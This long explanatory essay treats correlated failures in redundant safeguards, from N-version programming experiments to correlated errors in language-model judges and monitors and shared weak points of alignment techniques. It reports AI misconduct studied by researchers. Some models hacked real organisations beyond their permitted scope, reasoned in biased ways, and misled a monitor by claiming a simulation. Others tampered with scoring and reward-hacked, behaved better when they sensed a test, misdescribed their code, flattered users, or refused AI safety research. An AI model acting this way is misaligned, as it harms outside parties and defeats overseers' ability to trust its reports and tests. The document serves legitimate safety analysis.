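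Let θ(x) be the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. Because the teams work separately, two programs both fail on that particular input with probability θ(x)². In use, however, nobody knows in advance which input will come, so the joint failure rate is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. By the definition of variance,

probability that both fail = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

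E[θ] is the average failure rate of a single program, and its square is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how unevenly difficulty is spread over the inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Separately developed programs can therefore at best fail independently, and they fail together more often if some inputs are harder than others.

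Suppose that two programs each fail 10 percent of the time on the same 1 percent of inputs and never fail on the rest. Each program's average failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The rate at which both fail on the same input is 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000. If their failures were independent, the joint rate would be the square of the average rate, or one in 1,000,000. The difference, 0.000099, is the variance of the failure rate across inputs. The joint rate is higher because the first program fails only on the hard 1 percent of inputs, where the second also has a 10 percent chance of failing.

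| How difficulty is spread, with an average failure rate of 1 in 1,000 | Two programs fail together | Three programs fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Every input has a 0.1% failure rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% of inputs have a 10% failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.1% of inputs always cause failure | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

For two programs, the middle row gives the same joint rate as a β of 0.1. Adding a third program lowers the joint rate tenfold here but hardly at all under the beta-factor model. An assessor who has only measured how often pairs fail together therefore can't work out how much another safeguard would add.

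### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification, and the experimenters told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Each got a different set, because a shared set might have filtered out common faults.

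Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 percent. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255 inputs, about 100 standard deviations more than expected, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

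The published counts also show that failures cluster on particular inputs. A program picked at random fails on 0.07 percent of all inputs. On inputs where one program has failed, a second fails 1.8 percent of the time, and where two have failed, a third fails 8.5 percent of the time. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts a rise like this, because each further failure is evidence that the input is hard.

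Some of the joint failures happened because different programmers made the same mistake. The programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Roughly half of the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from the two universities had faults in common. The program written by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

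The experiment provoked a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programs were small classroom exercises written by a casual process, with too little testing and no proper rules for keeping the teams apart. They argued that better practice would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They cited their own six-program study, in which testing after acceptance revealed only one pair of identical faults.

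In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed Avizienis's published description of the method, and that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also pointed out that the six-program study had counted identical faults, while a voting system depends on whether programs fail on the same input. In their own data, many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. They thought the UCLA specification had left the teams little room to differ, because it ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms.

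The reply is partisan, but its best evidence came from other researchers. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics studied 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, the group also had to reject the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Neither side had run a controlled comparison of development methods, so the critics may still be right that better practice reduces joint failures. Knight and Leveson also acknowledged that their own result came from programs written for one small problem and might not apply to others.

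Their results still showed a benefit from redundancy. Single programs failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, and majority votes of three failed on about 4 in 100,000, a 17-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been several hundred-fold. In the NASA experiment, voting cut the failure rate from 6 in 1,000 to 2 in 10,000.

A good result for one set of programs doesn't justify assuming independence in the next project. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption at the reliability that life-critical systems need. The company's monitors pose the same difficulty on a smaller scale. To show with 95 percent confidence that one monitor misses fewer than one wrongful deletion in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 test deletions, all of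 them caught. To show with the same confidence that both monitors miss fewer than one in a million, it needs about three million test deletions, each caught by at least one monitor. The company can avoid the second test only by assuming that the monitors fail independently, which is what the test is meant to check.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one, so developers mostly used the method for safety-critical work. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that cheap code from language models has led people to experiment with it again. Developers also combine models to grade answers and to check one another's work. How much they gain depends on how often different models err on the same cases.

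*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. In data from the Helm leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, against 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In data from the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the corresponding figures were 42 and 13 percent.

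Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because exam writers design some wrong options to be tempting, and because good models will agree on the "wrong" answer where the answer key is mistaken. But these explanations can't easily account for the differences between pairs. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in their errors. So did pairs of more accurate models, even when they had different makers and architectures. A developer who replaces two mediocre monitors with two excellent ones may therefore find that each one misses less but that they share a larger proportion of their misses.

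The study measures whether two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Agreement matters for multiple-choice answers because two different wrong answers at least reveal that there is an error. A monitor that can only approve or block a command can miss a wrongful deletion only by approving it, so two monitors that both miss it always agree. Kim, Garg and colleagues also had the models grade each other. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too.

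A May 2026 study measured how often judges are wrong together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 pairs of sentences to nine models from seven model families. The judges had to say whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. Each judge was wrong on 28 to 36 percent of the pairs. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the design-effect formula, with judges in place of test prompts, gives

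9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

Adding more similar judges can't raise the panel's effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. By these figures, when one judge is wrong about a pair, another has roughly a 59 percent chance of being wrong too. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, that chance was 1.8 percent.

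The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single judge 71.8 percent. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 percent. Even when all nine judges gave the same label, it was wrong 9 percent of the time. On two other sets of sentences, the panel had 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes, and the best single judge beat the panel by several points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers.

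Some of this may reflect the test material, because a third of the pairs came from those on which the human annotators disagreed most, where the majority label is debatable. But human disagreement accounted for only 7 to 14 percent of the shortfall on the main set, depending on how finely Kohli divided the pairs by difficulty. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the inputs that are hard for language models are not simply those that people find hard. The judges shared a tendency to report contradictions where the annotators saw none. The annotators were also more independent of each other, with 5.79 effective votes on the same pairs. A person who checks the AI monitors' decisions may therefore add more than a tenth model would, at least on material like this.

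Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* found that ten ratings of the same item by one model are worth between one and two independent ratings. The correlation between ratings of an item was 0.50 to 0.93, so no number of repeated ratings could be worth more than two independent ones. The study also tested a standard method that estimates a judge's error rates from repeated ratings without knowing the right answers. Because the method assumes the ratings are independent, it counts consistency as accuracy. It underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set. A monitor that approves the same wrongful deletion ten times out of ten would look very reliable by this method.

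### Alignment techniques with the same weak points

Developers who use *defence in depth* combine several imperfect techniques for making AI systems safe, hoping that if one fails, another will still work. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten cases if they are perfectly correlated.

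Even a moderate degree of shared causes of failure removes most of the benefit of redundancy. Suppose that ten techniques can fail only under a condition that has a 20 percent chance of holding, and that when it holds, each fails half the time, independently of the others. Each technique has an overall failure probability of 0.1, but the chance that all ten fail is 0.2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 5,000.

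Dung and Mai look for such conditions in seven techniques:

- *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its output.
- *Reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF) uses another model's ratings, based on written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong generalisation* has a weaker supervisor train a more capable model.
- *Debate* has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
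- *Representation engineering* finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- *Iterated amplification* has a person split hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined results.

They then judge which techniques would be at risk under each of seven conditions.

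| Condition | Techniques at risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or advance in jumps | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to feign good aims | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with one another | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
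| Narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are the easiest to add to present training methods, but they have nearly the same weak points, since five of the seven conditions threaten all three. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only the last condition threatens both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, though they note that nobody has shown debate to work in a leading general-purpose model. They conclude that a technique can be worth developing even if it fails more often than the others, provided it fails in different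 circumstances.

The table records Dung and Mai's judgements, not measurements, and they call their analysis exploratory. Some entries are doubtful even by their own account. They mark iterated amplification as safe from feigned good aims and from collusion, but their discussion says it may be prone to both. The analysis also leaves out safeguards that act after training, such as testing and monitoring, so it doesn't cover the company's two monitors.

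A shared condition means that each technique has a non-negligible chance of failing when the condition holds. This also doesn't establish how often two techniques fail together. In the example with ten techniques, each failed half the time under the shared condition. If each failed 90 percent of the time under it, and the condition were rarer so that each technique's overall failure rate stayed the same, all ten would fail together about one time in 26. The table doesn't show which case applies, so nobody can calculate a β from it.

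### Where diversity still helps

Eckhardt and Lee's limit applies to programs that come from the same pool of developers. Suppose that two safeguards come from different processes, A and B, with their own difficulty functions. The same averaging then gives

probability that both fail = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, in which case two safeguards fail together less often than if they were independent. If each safeguard fails only on 1 percent of inputs, and 10 percent of the time on those, but the two sets of inputs don't overlap, the safeguards never fail together. The company should look for a second safeguard that works well on the inputs where the first tends to fail. A rule that blocks deletion of any folder with a live copy elsewhere would protect mirrored folders even if both AI monitors mistook them for duplicates. The rule might be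 useless against most other mistakes, and it could still fail along with the monitors if all three relied on the same faulty list of folders.

Diversity also helps more when the system can stop safely. Knight and Leveson describe a control system for the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 in which two programs run on different processors. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects, and backup procedures let the flight continue. Swedish railway engineers used two programs for signalling around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. Such a system goes wrong unnoticed only if both programs make matching errors, while a majority vote among three programs goes wrong if any two do.

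Among the 27 programs, majority votes of three programs failed about once in 27,000 inputs, but all three programs failed together only about once in 900,000. A system that stopped whenever the three disagreed would therefore have let far fewer errors through, but it would also have stopped about once in 480 inputs. For an agent that deletes files, a stop does little more than delay the work while someone looks at the folder.

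## Shared causes found behind AI failures

AI developers have nothing like the nuclear industry's decades of breakdown reports, but since 2025 they and outside researchers have published a few detailed accounts of failures and their causes. In most of these accounts, multiple bad outcomes shared a cause, which was either an error in the test environment, a flaw in training or a single release. Tests can also share a weakness, because models increasingly recognise them as tests.

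### Seven runs and one open connection

In 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which the player must retrieve secret information from a fictional target. They were told that they had no internet access, but each time a configuration error had left the connection open. The same outside partner had built all the exercises. The incidents involved Mythos 5, Opus 4.7, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an unreleased research model. The incidents spanned seven runs, because Opus 4.7 made the same mistake in four runs of one exercise.

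The seven runs count as roughly one failure when estimating how often evaluators accidentally leave a test connected to the internet, and as four at most when estimating how Claude models behave when that happens. All four Opus 4.7 runs mistook the same real company for the fictional target, which had nearly the same name. The model also found accounts in the company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. The remaining incidents are more independent of each other because Anthropic trained the models months apart and by different methods, but they still share a developer and a test builder.

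The total to use when calculating a failure rate is less clear. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, where Claude also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

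Seven runs in 481 million, or one in 69 million, is less reassuring than it sounds. The filter found signs of internet access in only 2 percent of the transcripts, so most of them could not have contained this failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs with internet access deliberately switched on, or about one in five.

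Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that could not be solved within its permitted scope and that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The audit record therefore lacked the condition that triggered the misbehaviour, just as the maintenance agent's record lacked mirrored folders.

An impossible task seems to be an important part of that condition. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and then tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but an error in Anthropic's test software blocked the command. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where the target disappeared, with a way to give up without penalty, the model gave up within four turns every time. The condition has arisen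 with more than one partner. AISI describes one of its own evaluations in which a configuration error made the task impossible, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert.

### What the models had in common

Anthropic repeatedly found biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm. These behaviours took different forms in different models. Mythos 5 kept asserting that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and when asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75 percent of the time.

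Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, the copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had done so in its written reasoning about 1 percent of the time. The difference came from what the model had already done and written, and every later action in the run shared that history.

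In a further experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope near the points where Mythos 5 had acted harmfully. The model stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns came in between. Because its actions depended so strongly on the preceding context, a run of nearly 1,900 actions contains far fewer than 1,900 independent chances to do the right thing.

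Anthropic faced the same problem when it asked whether the research model would have stopped by itself. In the real run, the model stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, allowing up to ten more actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5 percent of replays. If each stretch of ten actions gave it a fresh 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would have a 94 percent chance of stopping within 500 actions. If its decisions were perfectly correlated from one stretch to the next, it would stop in 5.5 percent of cases and continue indefinitely in the rest. Anthropic doesn't know which of these two scenarios is closer to the truth.

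To measure the behaviour in more models, Anthropic built simulated exercises with the same trap and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82 percent of 150 runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the program running the simulation actively tries to provoke bad behaviour. In another set of simulations, where models could finish ordinary coding work only by breaking out of their test environment, Mythos 5.1 never tried to break out. That clean record would have been poor evidence of how the model would behave in the hacking exercises.

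The incidents also show a safeguard failing for the same reason as the model. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's claims about a simulation misled the monitor too. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. The opposite happened with the research model's run, where the monitor flagged the harm only because the model had written about it, and flagged nothing when it saw the actions alone. Two copies of this monitor, one with access to the reasoning and one without, would have caught both runs, but two copies with the same access would have missed one.

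### Flaws that training spreads

Training can create a flaw that appears across seemingly unrelated subjects. The clearest demonstration is *emergent misalignment*. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a well-behaved model (trained it a little further) on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a list of 48 fixed in advance. When Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the insecure code alone can't explain the misalignment.

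Nadaf looked for a common cause inside a smaller open model with 14 billion parameters. He gave the model identical answers twice, once with an instruction that the speaker was dangerously reckless and once with an instruction that the speaker was careful. Because the answers were the same, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected how it represented the speaker. This gave four directions in the model's internal space for each of four subjects. The directions for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, and they were present before any harmful fine-tuning.

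He then tested whether these shared directions caused the misbehaviour. A fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 27.7 percent of the time. When Nadaf blocked the directions throughout fine-tuning, the rate fell to zero on all 83 groups of test questions. Blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised its rate of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 percent.

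On this account, the bad answers about dictators, crime and medicine come from one fault and should count as one failure. A fault that affects many subjects is easy for testers to find. If a model fails on 6 percent of varied questions, and the questions are roughly independent, a test of 48 questions will miss the fault only about 5 percent of the time. Removing the fault is harder. Three methods of editing the weights after training left the tendency in place, and blocking the directions during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow task.

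The evidence comes from one small model, and one result contradicts the original finding that insecure code led to more misaligned answers than the educational version. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model himself, it gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after the insecure version and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after the educational one. The blocking experiment still shows that broad misbehaviour can depend on a few internal directions, but it doesn't show that larger commercial models work the same way.

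Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a version of the experiment closer to commercial practice. Much of a modern model's training consists of automatically scored practice tasks, some of which have loopholes that let the model score well by cheating. In spring 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its practice tasks for about a month and flagged over 10 percent of them because they had loopholes, were broken or had other errors. It later trained a model on 80 tasks known to have loopholes. In simulations the model attacked outside systems, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader.

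In a simplified simulation of an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, a model trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of eight production models ever did. This shows that loopholes in training can produce such behaviour, but not that they caused the real incidents. Anthropic suspects that they contributed, but it found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. One likely contributor was its choice between two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which had been trained on a few tasks that rewarded the model for accepting defeat. Anthropic released the version trained without those tasks because employees found it more usable and its slightly worse alignment scores were within the usual variation between training runs. It now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake. In 12 simulated scenarios that scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the released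 model averaged about 4.1, while a version trained on a wider set of such tasks averaged about 2.8.

### One update for everyone

When a company releases a model with a flaw in its weights, that one flaw causes failures in many conversations. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time, so the update affected an enormous number of conversations. These failures shared a cause, so they count as only one failure for predicting how the next release will behave.

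In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a review published that May, OpenAI wrote that the update's standard evaluations had looked good and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. A few expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI thought the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of flattery, so a trial that asked whether users liked the model shared a bias with the training and was poorly suited to detecting the problem.

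OpenAI said it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. Even if all five had been flawless, the exact 95 percent upper bound on the chance of a bad update would have been 45 percent. Billions of good conversations with earlier versions could not have lowered that bound, because each update was only one trial of the release process.

### Tests that models recognise

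Researchers now measure how often models recognise that they are being tested. In 96 percent of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In the same research, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

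Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower because it counts only audit transcripts with strong signs that awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) explains that investigators looked for these signs in the model's internal activity. They found them in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say in which direction the awareness changed the model's choices, or by how much.

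A clean record could be much weaker evidence of safety if the model often suspected it was being tested. Suppose a model passes 10,000 safety tests and suspects a test in 96 percent of them. If good behaviour under suspicion is no evidence of how the model behaves otherwise, only 400 trials count, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.75 percent instead of 0.03 percent. This assumption is pessimistic, since a model can suspect a test and still behave as it would have anyway. But the count of 400 may also be too high, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

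Several experiments have tested whether models behave differently when they think they are being evaluated. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of evaluation increased its covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. In November 2026, peralice gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat and, in some runs, added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The line cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent, but that of the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57 to 53 percent.

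Peralice calls this work very tentative, and the comparison uses a single task. But Fable 5.2 also had a cheating rate near zero on almost every task in a larger set of such traps, yet it cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. Some of the results that looked honest were not, because the model had misdescribed what its code did. A record built only from obvious traps would have made the model look much more honest than it was.

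The largest comparison comes from AISI's investigation of its own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 5 in 1 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

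The improvement in Anthropic's newer models might reflect better values or better detection of tests. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which, because the newer models considered that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5.1's rate of harmful acts was 33 percent, about a hundred times AISI's figure. Anthropic counted a wider range of harmful acts, which explains some of the difference, but nobody has worked out how much.

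Another reason GPT-5.5's zero is weak evidence is that its written reasons for holding back were mostly practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's were mostly that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. An obstacle common to many scenarios can produce a clean record, just as a missing trigger can, and that record stops being informative once a more capable model can get past the obstacle.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish awareness that a test concerns alignment, which tends to restrain a model, from awareness that the surroundings are simulated, which can make harmful acts seem permissible. In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was fake. Since they were right, the rates of these actions may overstate the danger in real use. But Mythos 5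 wrongly concluded the same while on the real internet, so evaluators can't safely dismiss such results.

None of these measurements shows a model following the single test-time policy described earlier. Even after the drop from 34 to 7 percent, some cheating remained that testers could find.

### Scattered errors and repeatable ones

*The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes a paper that Anthropic researchers presented in April 2026 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The paper found instead that AI errors become more scattered as tasks get harder. A model that attempts a hard problem many times tends to go wrong in a different way each time. The researchers call this a "hot mess" and expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal.

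To separate the two kinds of error, they ran models repeatedly on the same problems and used a standard decomposition from statistics:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the correct answer and the model's average answer, so it measures mistakes that recur. Variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. Failures are incoherent if variance makes up most of the error.

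The same decomposition shows why incoherent failures would make a safety record more informative. Score a failed run 1 and a clean run 0, and let θ be the probability that a run of a particular task fails. The correct score is always 0, so the expected squared error on that task is θ, made up of a squared bias of θ² and a variance of θ(1 − θ). Averaged over all tasks, the share of the error due to bias is

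E[θ²] / E[θ].

This is also the probability that a second run of a task fails, given that the first one did. If failures are rare, it nearly equals the intracluster correlation ρ, where each task's repeated runs form a cluster. A high share of variance within tasks therefore means a low ρ, so repeated runs count as nearly independent trials.

The table compares three models, each with an average failure rate of one in 1,000, in two tests of 10,000 runs.

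| How failures are spread | Share of error due to variance | Chance of a clean record: 100 tasks, 100 runs each | Chance of a clean record: 10,000 tasks, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 0.1% failure rate | 99.9% | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| 1% of tasks have a 10% failure rate | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.1% of tasks always cause failure | 0% | 90% | 0.005% |

The first model has no safe tasks, so testers can find its failures by repeating any task. The third will probably get through the 100-task test without a failure, because repeating a task it can do reveals nothing new. The second model is a reason not to rely too much on the hot-mess result. Nine-tenths of its error is variance, but it still has a better than one-in-three chance of a clean record, because its scattered failures occur on only a few tasks.

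Kinne accepts that output becomes more variable on harder tasks, but disputes what the researchers conclude from it. They acknowledge that their method needs a known correct answer for every problem, but much real work has none. She argues that the method therefore overlooks a third kind of failure, which she calls epistemic drift. In this failure, a model stays consistent and passes its checks while its answers move steadily away from the truth.

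Kinne's objection about correct answers is sound, but her evidence for drift is weak. She cites a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices authorised in the United States, in which 43 percent of recalls came within a year of authorisation. Such early recalls are at least as consistent with devices being faulty from the start as with drift. Kinne also founded a company with a patent-pending method for detecting drift, so she has a commercial interest in the problem.

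It is also doubtful that the hot-mess finding applies to safety records, because it concerns hard tasks, on which models fail often. A company deciding whether to release an agent is usually dealing with a failure that almost never happens. The rare errors on easy school mathematics described earlier were concentrated on particular numbers, so a model's errors could well be repeatable on tasks it nearly always gets right, even if they are scattered on hard ones.

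The cybersecurity incidents don't fit neatly into either of the paper's categories. When Anthropic replayed the research model's deliberation about whether the internet was real, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75 percent of the time. Opus 4.7 confused the same two companies in four runs. These errors are repeatable, yet Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. A developer with good evidence that a model isn't scheming therefore can't assume that its failures will be random.

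## Using one model's record as evidence about the next

AI companies replace their models every few months, often before anyone has learned much about the old ones. Suppose the company with the maintenance agent replaces its model too. Its 10,000 clean episodes all came from the old model, and the company has to decide how much they count as evidence about the new one. Anthropic has argued publicly that a good part of such a record does count, first for a model much like its predecessor and then for a far more capable one.

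### The argument from earlier models

In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, might commit sabotage, meaning the use of access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The main worry was *dangerous coherent misaligned goals*, harmful aims that a model would pursue consistently in many situations while keeping them hidden. Part of the argument that Opus 4.6 lacks such goals rests on earlier models, and it has four premises and a conclusion.

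1. Many people used Anthropic's earlier models, including Opus 4.5, the immediate predecessor, and some of that use was high-stakes.
2. If any of those models had been coherently pursuing misaligned goals, people would probably have seen warning signs.
3. Nobody saw such signs.
4. Opus 4.6 is similar to Opus 4.5 in its training and capabilities.
5. Opus 4.6 is therefore very unlikely to have such goals.

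To support the premise about warning signs, Anthropic estimates that at any time the equivalent of dozens of full-time researchers are investigating its released models for serious misalignment. Opus 4.5 was poor at scheming subtly in tests designed to make it scheme. Anthropic also saw no major safety-relevant change in its models' behaviour between internal testing, internal use, ordinary public use and high-stakes public use. For example, Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code that merely satisfied the tests had appeared before release. The nearest thing to an exception was that Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, which Anthropic missed and AISI discovered.

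Anthropic doesn't claim that this kind of argument could show all its future models to be safe, because each use needs an earlier model that had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and showed no early warning signs under serious scrutiny. Someone might also poison one model's training data, which could make that model differ from its predecessor even if nothing else had changed. And a model might decide that being caught is too great a risk, and so do nothing noticeably wrong for many months after release. In that case, its good behaviour would not be sufficient evidence of good aims.

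Anthropic thought this kind of waiting very unlikely in current models because it expected to see less careful misbehaviour first, as a warning. But the absence of such misbehaviour is part of the clean record, so this argument relies on the same evidence it is meant to defend. Anthropic also mentions limited work on the models' internals, which is a different kind of evidence because a model that behaves well while it waits might still look different inside.

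### METR's doubts about similarity

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, a separate document on the same model, contains the same argument. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It also agreed that Anthropic's current training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous coherent goals.

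METR was less sure about the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Anthropic had told it privately how scale and training had changed between the two, and METR made its own measurements of both. It judged that the changes might well be too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong assurance about its successor. METR classed this as a minor issue, very unlikely to change the main conclusion. Outsiders can't easily check who is right, because Anthropic redacted part of its published comparison of the two models, and METR reworded this point to reveal less about the changes.

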